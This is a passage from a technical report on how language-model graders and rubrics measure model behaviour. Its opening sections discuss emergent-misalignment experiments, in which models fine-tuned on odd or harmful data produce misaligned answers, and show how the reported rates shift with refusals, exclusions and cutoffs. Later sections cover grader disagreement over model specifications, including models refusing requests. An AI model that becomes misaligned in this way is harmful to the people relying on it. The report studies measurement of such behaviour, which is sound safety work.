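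The choice of denominator also affects ordinary comparisons between models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on two harmless but odd datasets, one expressing unpopular tastes in art and music and the other full of references to excrement. They generated 1,200 answers from each resulting model. Among coherent answers, 54 of 918 from the first model were misaligned (5.9%), compared with 47 of 1,039 from the second (4.5%). Out of all 1,200 answers, the rates would be 4.5% and 3.9%. More than half of the gap between 5.9% and 4.5% therefore comes from excluding more incoherent answers for the first model than for the second.

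Refusals raise the same question. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are incoherent, 30 are clear refusals and 50 are other coherent answers, 10 of them misaligned. Each of the following rates is defensible:

| Denominator | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| All answers | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% |
| Coherent answers, including refusals | 10 ÷ 80 = 12.5% |
| Coherent answers, excluding refusals | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% |

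Domingues and colleagues keep refusals in the denominator for dangerous requests, where refusing is the right response. They leave refusals out for factual questions, because a refusal gives the grader nothing to compare with the reference answer. Africa and Mani count every refusal as aligned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) drops any answer without a numerical alignment score, including refusals. If training makes a model refuse more often, its misalignment rate can fall when refusals count as aligned but stay the same when they are dropped, even though its other answers are no safer.

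Researchers also exclude answers by topic. *Conditional misalignment* removes program code in some experiments and recipes in another, because the fine-tuned models tend to produce them whatever the question. Nadaf removes bad answers on the same topic as the harmful training data, since bad financial advice from a model trained on bad financial advice isn't emergent. In one experiment, the misalignment rates with and without a constraint on training were 33.3% and 33.7%. The exclusion lowered them to 20.9% and 22.6%, which increased the difference from 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points.

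The averaging method can change the rate even when the answers and exclusions stay the same. The 27.7% rate for Nadaf's misaligned model was calculated by weighting each prompt equally. Weighting each answer equally lowers it to 23.0%, because some prompts have 50 answers and others only four.

### Ceiling effects

A ceiling effect occurs when a grader scores nearly all answers near the top of the scale. A low cutoff can't distinguish between those answers. Suppose all of one model's answers score 95, while half of another's score 95 and half score 90. Any cutoff up to 90 gives both models a failure rate of 0%. A cutoff of 92 gives them failure rates of 0% and 50%, so a small difference in scores becomes a large difference in failure rates.

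Nadaf's grader gave the model an average alignment score of 94.3 before any harmful training, and counted none of its 400 answers as misaligned. A rate of zero is evidence against severe misalignment but can't reveal milder changes. Domingues and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used most, but an average shift of 0.18 on EMERGE's discrimination questions. The two results also come from different questions and rubrics, so the ceiling may be only part of the reason they differ.

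Coherence scores can reach a ceiling too. The lowest coherence score among the 2,100 answers from Nadaf's misaligned model was 70, so neither the usual floor of 50 nor a floor of 60 would exclude any of them. One variant in *Conditional misalignment* raises the floor to 99 to keep only clearly coherent answers. If the scores are whole numbers, only a score of 100 passes. That floor would have excluded both of the reference answers Nadaf used to test the grader, which were chosen as clear examples of good and bad behavior and scored 98 and 85 for coherence.

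Changing the cutoff can't fix a ceiling caused by the rubric. Without its warning criterion, the example rubric gives answer A a score of 1.00, the same as an answer that includes the warning, so no cutoff can separate them.

### Which claims survive a different cutoff

Claims about direction and ranking often hold when the cutoff changes, especially if the effect is large. When Nadaf blocked the persona pattern during harmful training, misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero and the average alignment score rose from 34.0 to 93.4. Moving the cutoff a little wouldn't reverse a change of that size. Close rankings are more likely to change, as the middle of the EMERGE table shows.

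Absolute rates usually don't survive. The table gives the rates Gupta and colleagues found for their two oddly trained models when they changed the grader and the rule but kept the same answers:

| Grader and rule | Unpopular tastes | Excrement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, below 30 | 3.72% | 3.15% | 0.57 points |
| GPT-4o mini, 30 or below | 9.62% | 6.78% | 2.84 points |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted score | 5.88% | 4.52% | 1.36 points |
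| GPT-5 mini, below 30 | 8.02% | 5.18% | 2.84 points |
| GPT-5 mini, 30 or below | 12.87% | 7.18% | 5.69 points |

The model trained on unpopular tastes has the higher rate in every row, but the gap varies tenfold. All five rows use the same two sets of answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent comparisons would be. With the weighted scores, the gap is about 1.3 times its standard error, so the order could be due to chance and a new set of answers could reverse it.

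Changing the cutoff most easily reverses comparisons with a number from outside the study. Gupta and colleagues compared their results with a rate of 4.01% that another study reported for a model trained on deliberately harmful code. Both of their models trained on harmless data look better than that model in the first row and worse in the other four. Likewise, a developer whose limit was 5% misaligned answers would release the model trained on unpopular tastes under the first rule and reject it under the others.

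## Audits of specifications and graders already in use

Most of the experiments so far changed a rubric, a prompt or a cutoff and measured the effect. An audit examines instructions and grades as they are. The earlier check for badly ordered weights in expert-written rubrics was a small audit. Audits can show that a defect occurs in a document people use. However, there is usually no defect-free version of the document to compare it with, so it can be hard to tell a defect in the instructions from a weakness in the grader.

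### The stress test of OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. It has no weights or scores, but it works as a rubric when a grader has to decide whether an answer complies with it. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, searched the April 2025 version for contradictions and ambiguities:

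1. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a user request that forces a trade-off between the two values.
2. Models also wrote two slanted versions of each request, one leaning strongly towards each value. This left more than 410,000 usable requests, about 300,000 of them clearly distinct.
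3. Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.
4. For each value, Claude Opus 4 described seven ways of answering, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favoring it (6). Each real answer then received the score of the description it matched best.

The disagreement on a request is the standard deviation of the models' scores, taken for whichever value has the larger one:

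disagreement = max(SD of scores on value 1, SD of scores on value 2)

One request asks for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will cut costs by 50%, with no caveats. It sets task adherence against business optimization. If five models scored 1, 1, 2, 5 and 5 for task adherence and 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 for business optimization, the standard deviations would be 1.8 and 0.5, and the disagreement would be the larger of the two, 1.8. Zhang and colleagues counted disagreement of 1.5 or more as high, which requires at least two models to score 3 or more points apart on the same value.

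Three graders (Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then read the whole Model Spec, a request and an answer from one of the five OpenAI models. Each returned "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". An answer failed if most of the graders called it anything other than compliant. The researchers sampled 1,000 requests from each of three groups:

| Requests | All five answers pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
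|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues focus on the last column. If five different answers all fail, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. For example, the researchers describe requests for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses. Providing it breaks the safety rules, and refusing breaks the instruction to assume the user has good intentions.

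The rise from 1.1% to 5.1% is weaker evidence of contradictions than it appears, because failures of every kind became more common. Among requests with at least one failure, all five answers failed in 4.6% of cases in the first group (11 of 239) and 6.2% in the last (51 of 821), a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures still give the argument some support, because more varied answers should make unanimous failure rarer, and its share of these requests didn't fall.

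Unanimous failure can also have other causes. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec tells them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues see a tension between this instruction and the principle of factual accuracy, but the models may have broken a clear rule. An "ambiguous" verdict also counts against an answer, so some failures may reflect a grader's doubts about the text rather than a breach.

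The failure rate also depends on how the graders' verdicts are combined. Among the requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed most, all five answers failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote and 49.4% of the time when one grader's objection was enough to fail an answer. None of these rates applies to ordinary use, because the researchers designed every request to create a conflict. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since April 2025, including in October and December of that year, so some of the disputed passages may have changed.

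### A disputed case

The graders often disagreed. Across 5,000 answers, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Pairs of graders agreed 72.3% of the time on average, compared with about 52% expected by chance, and the kappa for all three graders was 0.42.

In one case, a homeschooling parent asks for a science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change but still prepares the children for college. The OpenAI model's output is a detailed outline without the two topics, along with a note that a well-rounded education is important and a suggestion to cover a variety of scientific principles.

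The grader o3 marked this answer compliant. The request is legal, the topics in the outline are standard science, and the answer contains no false statement. Claude Sonnet 4 marked it non-compliant because, under the Model Spec, answers should be factually accurate and emphasize the best-supported scientific positions, and this answer deliberately omits two of them.

Both readings are reasonable, and they differ on whether a rule about accuracy covers only what an answer asserts or also what it omits at the user's request. Adding one sentence to the Model Spec could settle this. Until then, a model trained on o3's verdicts would learn to write such outlines, and one trained on Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts would learn to avoid them.

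### Is the text unclear, or do the graders differ?

Zhang and colleagues read the graders' explanations and attributed most of the disagreement to the Model Spec. The graders might instead disagree about any text, because they differ in strictness, make different mistakes or vary from run to run.

Strictness alone can't explain most of it. If one grader flags 48.1% of answers and another 35.5%, they must disagree on at least 12.6%. The table compares this minimum with the actual disagreement:

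| Graders | Minimum disagreement | Actual disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 | 12.6% | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6% | 27.6% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 23.2% |

In the last pair, the two graders flagged almost the same number of answers but often flagged different ones. Claude Sonnet 4 isn't always the stricter grader. When a user asked how a bank's loan algorithm works, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted an answer that gave a simplified teaching example, while o3 failed it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice.

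Mistakes and rerun variation are harder to rule out. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) measured graders' agreement with themselves and with each other on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, using a fixed pair of answers to each. GPT-4.1 had a weighted kappa of 0.76 with its own rerun, 0.55 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.44 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These weighted kappas aren't strictly comparable with the 0.42 for the Model Spec, but they suggest that 0.42 isn't unusual for graders from different companies, even with much shorter instructions.

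Yorke also changed the instructions and the grader separately. An outcome here is a win for either model or a tie, and the last column subtracts the changes expected from reruns:

| Change from the default setup | Outcomes changed | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | 21.2% | |
| Criteria put accuracy first | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Verdict without reasoning, with shorter instructions | 41.6% | 28.2 points |
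| Gemini 2.5 Flash replaces GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 19.0 points |

Replacing the grader changed far more outcomes than rewriting the criteria, though fewer than removing the reasoning. Yorke tested the Gemini grader only once, months before the other setups, so that comparison is rougher. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found large differences between graders even on the relatively simple task of judging whether an answer is accurate. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, compared with 28.9 points for switching to a more detailed prompt.

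The wording of the Model Spec probably causes some of the disagreement in the cases that Zhang and colleagues print, because the graders' explanations rest on different readings of particular rules. But the kappa of 0.42 can't show how much of the overall disagreement comes from the text. A better test would be to rewrite the disputed passages and have the same graders score the same answers again. If agreement rose by more than it does between reruns with the text unchanged, that would suggest the old wording had caused some of the disagreement.

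### SpecEval and a rule that graders read literally

Graders can also agree on a verdict that defeats the purpose of a rule. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) split three companies' published guidelines into 118 statements, had GPT-4.1 write prompts to test each one, and kept 20 prompts per statement. Sixteen models answered the prompts, and graders judged each answer only against the statement its prompt was meant to test.

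The audit's main measure is three-way consistency, which is how often a company's model follows the company's own document according to the company's own grader. Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. These scores don't show which company's models behave best, because the documents and graders differ too. Averaging the verdicts of all three companies' graders gave similar results, so lenient self-grading probably isn't the main reason for the gap. But that averaging doesn't remove the large differences between the documents. Google's, for example, is a list of rules from 2022 for Sparrow, a research chatbot.

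Most models scored poorly on OpenAI's statement about preventing imminent harm. Under this statement, a model should try to prevent real-world harm, but it should give a disclaimer and generic safety advice instead of advice that could cause physical injury if wrong. Several models responded to an emergency by explaining how to perform CPR, and the graders marked them non-compliant.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the graders followed the statement's narrow wording rather than its spirit, and that the statement is poorly specified. The second point seems more important. CPR instructions serve the first half of the statement but violate the second, so the criterion is internally inconsistent. A grader would have had to ignore an explicit restriction to accept the answers.

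The low scores are averages over three graders, so the graders mostly agreed. A search for disagreement, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, could therefore miss this defect. SpecEval's verdicts, conversely, would not reveal conflicts between parts of the document. Its graders see one statement at a time, so an answer can fail on one statement for doing what another requires.

### Graders that settle contested terms

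A developer who uses only one grader may never learn that a term is disputed. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" to describe what happens when a model settles on one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the discussion people would normally have to choose between them. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" asked ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of having people review each book.

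Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish two problems that this report's definition of ambiguity combines. A term can have several separate meanings, such as physical, emotional and reputational harm for "harmful", or it can have one meaning but no exact boundary, like "tall". Many rubric terms have both problems. Even if a rubric specifies emotional harm, a grader still has to decide how much distress counts as harm.

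Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models, like people, often have to settle ambiguous terms, but they give three reasons to treat models differently. One model can apply the same interpretation to an enormous number of cases. Users tend to treat its output as final, whereas they might discuss a colleague's answer. And a court's or medical body's interpretation has named authors, recorded reasons and often a way to appeal, while a model's usually has none of these.

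If a company uses one grader to assign a million training rewards, that grader's interpretation of a term such as "respectful" becomes the company's policy, although nobody chose it. Using more graders doesn't necessarily help, because different models may interpret the term the same way.

This is a conceptual argument supported by examples, and it doesn't measure how often collapse occurs or how much harm it does. Fixing an interpretation can also be useful, because a benchmark needs a consistent rule, and a debatable rule that everyone can read may be better than a vague one. The objection is strongest when the interpretation stays hidden. Letting graders return "ambiguous" helps only if someone reads those cases. Merging them with the failures, as the Model Spec study did, hides them again.

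### Failure categories that overlap

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, found severe overlap in a scheme for classifying mistakes in mathematical reasoning. Twelve models solved school-level word problems in eleven languages. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 2,316 solutions and looked for evidence of three kinds of failure:

- **Compositional Collapse:** the model notices a necessary part of the problem, then drops or misuses it.
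- **Reasoning Drift:** the early steps are correct, but a later step introduces an error that spreads.
- **Format Instability:** the answer breaks a required format.

A fourth category, Mismodeling, covered failures with no evidence for the other three.

The first two definitions, Collapse and Drift, overlap. Suppose a tank fills at 3 liters a minute for ten minutes and then at 5 liters a minute for ten more. A model notes the change of rate but uses 3 liters a minute throughout, and answers 60 liters instead of 80. This error counts as Collapse because the model dropped a part it had noted, and also as Drift because its early steps were correct and a later one was wrong.

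The grader could report evidence for several kinds of failure, and did so for 50.1% of the 1,546 failures. Nearly all of these were Collapse together with Drift. The published figures imply roughly this breakdown:

| Evidence found | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Collapse only | 26% |
| Collapse and Drift | 49% |
| Drift only | 15% |
| None of the three | 9% |
| Other combinations | 1% |

A program gave each failure a single label by testing the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. When it tested for Collapse first, Collapse was the most common label for all twelve models. When Beesetty swapped the tests for Collapse and Drift, Drift became the most common label for eleven of them. Across all six possible orders, Collapse accounted for between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures.

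Claude Sonnet 5, which was also the grader, was the only model whose leading category didn't change. Only 10.9% of its failures had evidence for two or more categories. Its mistakes may have been easier to classify, or it may have judged its own work differently, and the study can't separate these explanations.

This is the clearest effect of overlap in any of the audits, because the evidence stayed fixed and only the order of the tests changed. The two categories may still be useful, and Beesetty could have avoided the problem by reporting every category that applied. The share of failures with any evidence of Collapse is the same whatever the order, though its accuracy still depends on the grader.

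The grader often seemed wrong about Collapse. Two native speakers per language independently judged the same failures and agreed with each other fairly well (kappa 0.66), but the grader's agreement with either set of reviewers was below 0.10. Beesetty then gave the same model the reviewers' instructions. On 106 failures for which both gave a definite verdict, its kappa with the second set of reviewers rose from 0.15 to 0.64.

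Only the instructions changed in this experiment, so it is close to the test that the Model Spec study lacks. The original prompt had a broader definition, which included parts of a problem that the model had "invented". It also asked for evidence of every kind of failure, gave no example, and told the grader to compare the solution with the reference answer. Beesetty changed all four together, so the experiment shows that the instructions mattered but not which difference mattered most. The new instructions also let the grader answer "unclear", which it did for 26 of 142 failures, whereas the original prompt forced it to decide.

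Some of the supposed reasoning failures came from faulty questions. One problem asks what percentage of some puppies have spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations dropped the words "with spots" from a phrase saying that 702 of the 900 puppies have spots. The reference answer was still 801 ÷ 900 = 89%, but the translated question supports 99 ÷ 900 = 11%. On these two versions, the grader reported Collapse in 27 of 32 answers, while the two sets of reviewers reported it in 4 and 8. Beesetty found the fault only by reading the questions on which the grader and the reviewers disagreed most.

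### Correlated grades on Arena-Hard

Most rubrics don't force a grader to choose one category, so researchers usually look for overlap between criteria by checking whether their grades rise and fall together. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) did this with Arena-Hard in *Style Outweighs Substance*. GPT-4o made 12,000 judgments comparing pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations among many measured ones.

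They found three factors, which they named Quality, Accuracy and Brevity. The table shows the loadings, which are the correlations between each criterion and each factor:

| Criterion | Quality | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Completeness | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.31 |
| Style | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Conciseness | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.60 |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.02 |

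Correctness, completeness and style all load heavily on the Quality factor. The correlation that the factor model implies between two criteria is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. For correctness and style, this is 0.81 × 0.81 + 0.57 × 0.33 − 0.10 × 0.33, or about 0.81. A grader that prefers one answer's style therefore usually judges that answer more correct too.

The grading prompt contains some overlap. Its definition of correctness includes following instructions about style and format. It also includes a note that short answers typically score higher on correctness, and repeats the note for conciseness. This is the most explicit overlap in the wording, yet the implied correlation between correctness and conciseness is almost zero (−0.03). Correctness and completeness have quite separate definitions, but their implied correlation is 0.85. Correlations between grades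 are therefore a poor guide to where the wording overlaps.

The follow-up, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), used the same five criteria with four smaller or older graders. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. The researchers also tested whether the five grades predicted the grader's overall verdict, first with a weighted sum and then with a formula that allowed for curved relationships and interactions. The variance left unexplained was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning switched off.

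This evidence doesn't fully support the claim by Feuer, Tseng and colleagues that graders don't follow their rubrics and that much of the ranking is noise. Their prompt told graders to consider how much each criterion matters for the kind of question being asked. If answer A is more correct and answer B is more concise, a grader could properly prefer A for a medical question and B for an advertising slogan, even if the grades on all five criteria were the same for both questions. No single formula could predict both verdicts from those grades. To find out how much of the unexplained variance is noise, the researchers would have to rerun the grader on the same answers.

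### Overlap, a halo effect or a real link

Grades on different criteria may be correlated for at least three reasons: the criteria may overlap in meaning, the grader's general impression of an answer may influence every grade (a halo effect), or the qualities may really occur together in good answers. The same explanations are possible for UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with separate grades for several qualities.

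*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) supports the halo explanation, arguing that language models often conflate separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. There is better evidence that a real correlation between qualities can be enough to produce correlated scores. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* examined KR-20, a coefficient that rises when the items on a checklist are correlated. The coefficient was 0.522 for the grader's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect grader would have produced almost the same value.

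The match was partly luck, because the grader's errors clustered in a way that raised the coefficient. In simulations in the same paper that held the grader's error rate fixed, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how widely the answers varied in quality. A high correlation between criteria can therefore arise simply because a benchmark compares very good models with very bad ones.

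Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Overlap in the rubric | Rewriting the definitions to separate them lowers the correlation |
| Halo effect | Changing one quality of an answer also changes the grades for the others |
| Real link | Known correct verdicts show the same correlation |

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues came close to testing for a halo effect. When they rewrote one model's answers in a sarcastic tone while trying to keep the facts, its overall score fell by 96%, compared with only 13% when they changed one important fact in each answer. These results don't establish a halo effect, because the published losses are for the overall score. Showing one would require the correctness grade to fall when only the tone changed.

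Grading each criterion in a separate call is another partial test, because the grader then can't copy its verdict from one criterion to the next. When Feuer, Tseng and colleagues tried this, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of the models didn't. They conclude that grading all the criteria together didn't cause the problems they found, but a stable ranking isn't enough to show this, because the correlations between criteria could have fallen without changing the ranking.

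For Arena-Hard, the correlations between criteria seem most likely to come from a mixture of a real link between the qualities being graded and a halo effect in the grader, with overlap in the criteria's wording playing a smaller part. The near-zero correlation between correctness and conciseness is evidence against wording as the main cause. The available data can't show how much of the rest comes from the grader and how much from the answers, because nobody has correct verdicts for all five criteria.

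### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

A grader's verdict should depend on the answer, but it may be possible to predict the verdict without reading the answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* used Qwen2.5-7B to grade four models' answers on HealthBench, then trained a small classifier to predict each verdict from the criterion's text alone, using about 43,000 criteria.

The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on met and unmet criteria, was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Its plain accuracy is less impressive, because always predicting the more common verdict would have been right 78% to 89% of the time and more accurate than the classifier for two of the four models. The classifier also did better than chance on criteria for research reports, so the pattern isn't limited to medicine.

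This is an association, and it would exist even with a perfect grader, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Suppose 95% of answers meet "replies in the user's language" and 10% meet "adjusts the dose for kidney disease". Someone who always guessed "met" for the first and "unmet" for the second would be right 92.5% of the time without reading any answers or learning anything about the grader.

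Other patterns in the study also have innocent explanations. Longer criteria were more often unmet, perhaps because they contain more requirements. Words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in unmet criteria, some of which are probably penalty criteria that a good answer should leave unmet.

The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal effect. To test whether difficulty was the whole explanation, they kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one answer that met it and one that didn't. The grader gave the expected pair of verdicts in 37.7% of 493 cases, gave both answers the same verdict in 44.4%, and reversed the expected verdicts in 17.8%. The reversals suggest that the grader was weak or that some answers didn't meet or fail the criterion as intended, although the researchers checked the answers by hand.

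A grader that responds so little to the answer could be relying on the criterion's wording or making errors unrelated to it. Training the same classifier on physicians' verdicts would show how much of the predictability comes from difficulty. To test for an effect of wording, researchers could rephrase each criterion without changing its meaning and see whether the grader's verdicts move in the direction the classifier predicts.

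## Comparisons with human graders

Developers usually validate a grader by having people score some of the same answers and comparing the two sets of scores. For yes-or-no criteria, they report percentage agreement or kappa. For scores on a scale, they report a correlation or the mean error, which is the average distance between the grader's score and the human one. Nagl (2026) points out in *SoK*, a review of legal grading, that the correlation can be perfect even when every grade is three points too high. Such an error doesn't affect a ranking, but it can pass answers that should fail.

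The comparison treats the human scores as correct, which assumes that the people applied the rubric properly and that other qualified people would have given similar scores.

### How far people agree with each other

Human graders can disagree widely on law exams. Nagl reports a 1968 experiment by Klein and Hart in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the essays rather than the graders, was 0.58 for a single professor. In Germany, Hufeld (2024) had 15 or 16 people grade each of 15 exam scripts on an 18-point scale. They had a model solution but no point scheme, and the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by 6.47 points on average. Strecker and colleagues (2026) compared two groups of graders on another German exam and found a spread of 5.25 points without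 a point scheme and 2.94 with one, so part of the disagreement seems to come from the graders' instructions.

Averaging several people removes much of the noise. If one grader has reliability r and the graders' errors are independent, then for k graders:

reliability of the mean = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

With k = 17 and r = 0.58 this gives 0.96, the figure Klein and Hart found for the professors' mean grade.

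The same formula shows how a validation study can make a grader look better than human reviewers when it is only about as good. In BenGER, a benchmark of German case solutions that Nagl helped to build, the grader's scores correlated at 0.76 with the mean of three reviewers, while the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.63. These figures are not directly comparable, because individual reviewers' scores are noisier than an average. The mean of three such reviewers has a reliability of 0.84, so a fourth reviewer should correlate with it at about √(0.63 × 0.84) = 0.73, close to the grader's 0.76.

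### Where graders and people disagree

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, compared three graders with nine human annotators on 303 long reports by AI research agents. Experts had written 2,593 criteria for the 101 prompts. The study measured agreement with macro F1. For each possible verdict, F1 combines how often the humans agree when the grader gives that verdict with how often the grader agrees when the humans give it, and macro F1 averages the results. With yes-or-no verdicts, the graders' macro F1 ranged from 0.72 to 0.76.

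Most of the disagreements were on implicit criteria, which cover things a well-informed reader would expect although the prompt doesn't ask for them, but these criteria are also very numerous. The rate of disagreement was slightly higher for criteria on the use of references and the synthesis of information, so the study doesn't show that implicit criteria are the hardest to grade. Mandatory criteria, which carry the largest weights, had a lower rate of disagreement than optional ones, and this should limit the effect of disagreements on total scores.

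Abdoli and colleagues name implicit cultural reasoning as the main weakness of language-model graders, but their evidence is indirect. Native speakers and five language-model graders scored the same 302 answers to questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. The models' mean errors ranged from 10.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 13.0 for Grok 4.3. Every model was less accurate on questions about culture than on questions about language, by 1.8 to 4.8 points. However, cultural questions also have explicit criteria, and the researchers left the comparison of individual criteria to future work.

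Four of the five graders were too lenient overall, probably partly because of how the experts wrote the penalty criteria. They wrote them after reading each answer, and only for errors they had found in it. The human verdict on every penalty was therefore "error present", so a grader could disagree only by being more lenient.

The human graders also had different standards, and the Egyptian experts were more lenient than the Iraqi ones. One expert graded each answer. Misattributed customs and ambiguous framing, which take judgment to identify, were about 117 and 39 times as frequent in the Iraqi data as in the Egyptian data. Invented facts, which are easier to recognize as wrong, were only 1.7 times as frequent. Abdoli and colleagues suspect that much of the gap comes from the experts rather than the models they graded.

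For agent tasks, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* collected 2,458 pairs of an output and a single criterion. Two groups of people labelled every pair independently, agreed on 90.4% (kappa 0.81) and then settled their disagreements by rechecking the evidence. Against the final labels, the results were:

| Task | Pairs | Best of 18 graders (balanced accuracy) | People (balanced accuracy) |
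|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 1,615 | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 94.5% |
| Coding by agents | 843 | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) | 90.5% |

Coding is harder to grade, perhaps because the record of an agent's work averages 49,000 tokens, about seven times the length of a research report. The weakest results in coding were on criteria about tool use and following project rules.

The human scores in the table are less informative than they look, because their average depends only on how often the two groups disagreed. When both groups gave the same yes-or-no verdict, it became the final label, and when they differed, exactly one of them matched the final label. They disagreed on 9.6% of verdicts, so their average plain accuracy had to be 100 − 9.6 ÷ 2 = 95.2%, even if both groups often made the same mistake. The researchers had also removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or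 unverifiable, so the results describe how well graders apply clear criteria.

### Yes-or-no verdicts and partial credit

Nagl recommends yes-or-no criteria for law exams, partly because experts agree best on them, but most of the evidence for this comes from outside law. The claim that experts agree "almost perfectly" rests on ProfBench, a benchmark for other professional fields. On the yes-or-no criteria of Legal Research Bench, the kappa between attorneys was only 0.64. The language-model graders' kappa with the majority of three attorneys was 0.71 to 0.73 on 341 items, but this compares a grader with a pooled verdict rather than with individual attorneys.

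*ResearchRubrics* shows the effect of the scale more directly. With three verdicts (satisfied, partially satisfied and not satisfied), macro F1 averaged 0.55. Merging "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied" raised it to 0.73. Much of that rise comes simply from having fewer verdicts, since random guessing that gives each verdict as often as people do would score about 0.33 with three verdicts and 0.50 with two. As a share of the distance from chance to perfect, agreement rose from 32% to 46%, which is a real improvement but a smaller one than the rise in raw scores.

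Merging verdicts also discards information, as Nagl notes. Suppose an answer to the sore-throat question tells the user to see a doctor if symptoms get worse but doesn't mention breathing. Partial credit would place it between an answer with the full warning and an answer with no safety advice. A yes-or-no criterion gives it the same score as one of them.

Removing partial credit may not change rankings. In *ResearchRubrics*, the three research agents kept the same order, and the gap between the best and the worst was 11.1 points with partial credit and 12.8 without it. A student, or a developer looking for small improvements, has more reason to want partial credit.

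### Splitting a rubric into parts

Dev and colleagues compared five grading methods on four sets of work that experts had scored: 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 answers about biology techniques and 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA. In the simplest method, the grader received the whole rubric and returned one score. Two methods split the rubric. In one, used for the biology and DNA tasks, the grader judged each item in a separate call and a program added up the results. In the other, used for the essays and harmful requests, a model turned the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria and an algorithm set their weights. In the fourth method, a model rewrote the rubric in more detail. In the fifth, a program called DSPy searched for a better prompt.

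The table gives the mean error against the expert scores, normalized for the length of each scale. The first number is for the whole rubric and the second for the split one.

| Grader | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136, 0.180 | 0.133, 0.387 | 0.263, 0.155 | 0.060, 0.081 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134, 0.136 | 0.098, 0.235 | 0.120, 0.144 | 0.038, 0.086 |
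| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128, 0.142 | 0.114, 0.218 | 0.152, 0.136 | 0.041, 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119, 0.155 | 0.105, 0.196 | 0.131, 0.146 | 0.045, 0.076 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129, 0.167 | 0.146, 0.251 | 0.175, 0.148 | 0.105, 0.131 |

Splitting increased the error in 17 of the 20 comparisons. The three exceptions were the smaller models grading the biology answers, whose rubrics had up to 22 items. Only the improvement for Claude 3.5 Haiku was large compared with its uncertainty. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have difficulty applying many criteria at once.

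This is good evidence against assuming that finer rubrics give better grades, but it doesn't isolate the effect of splitting criteria, because a model wrote the smaller criteria for the essays and harmful requests, and the algorithm tuned their weights on synthetic answers. The way the humans graded also favours some methods. The essay experts each gave one overall score, so a grader that does the same has an advantage. The biologists worked from lists of items, and theirs is the only set on which splitting ever helped. All five graders are old by late-2026 standards.

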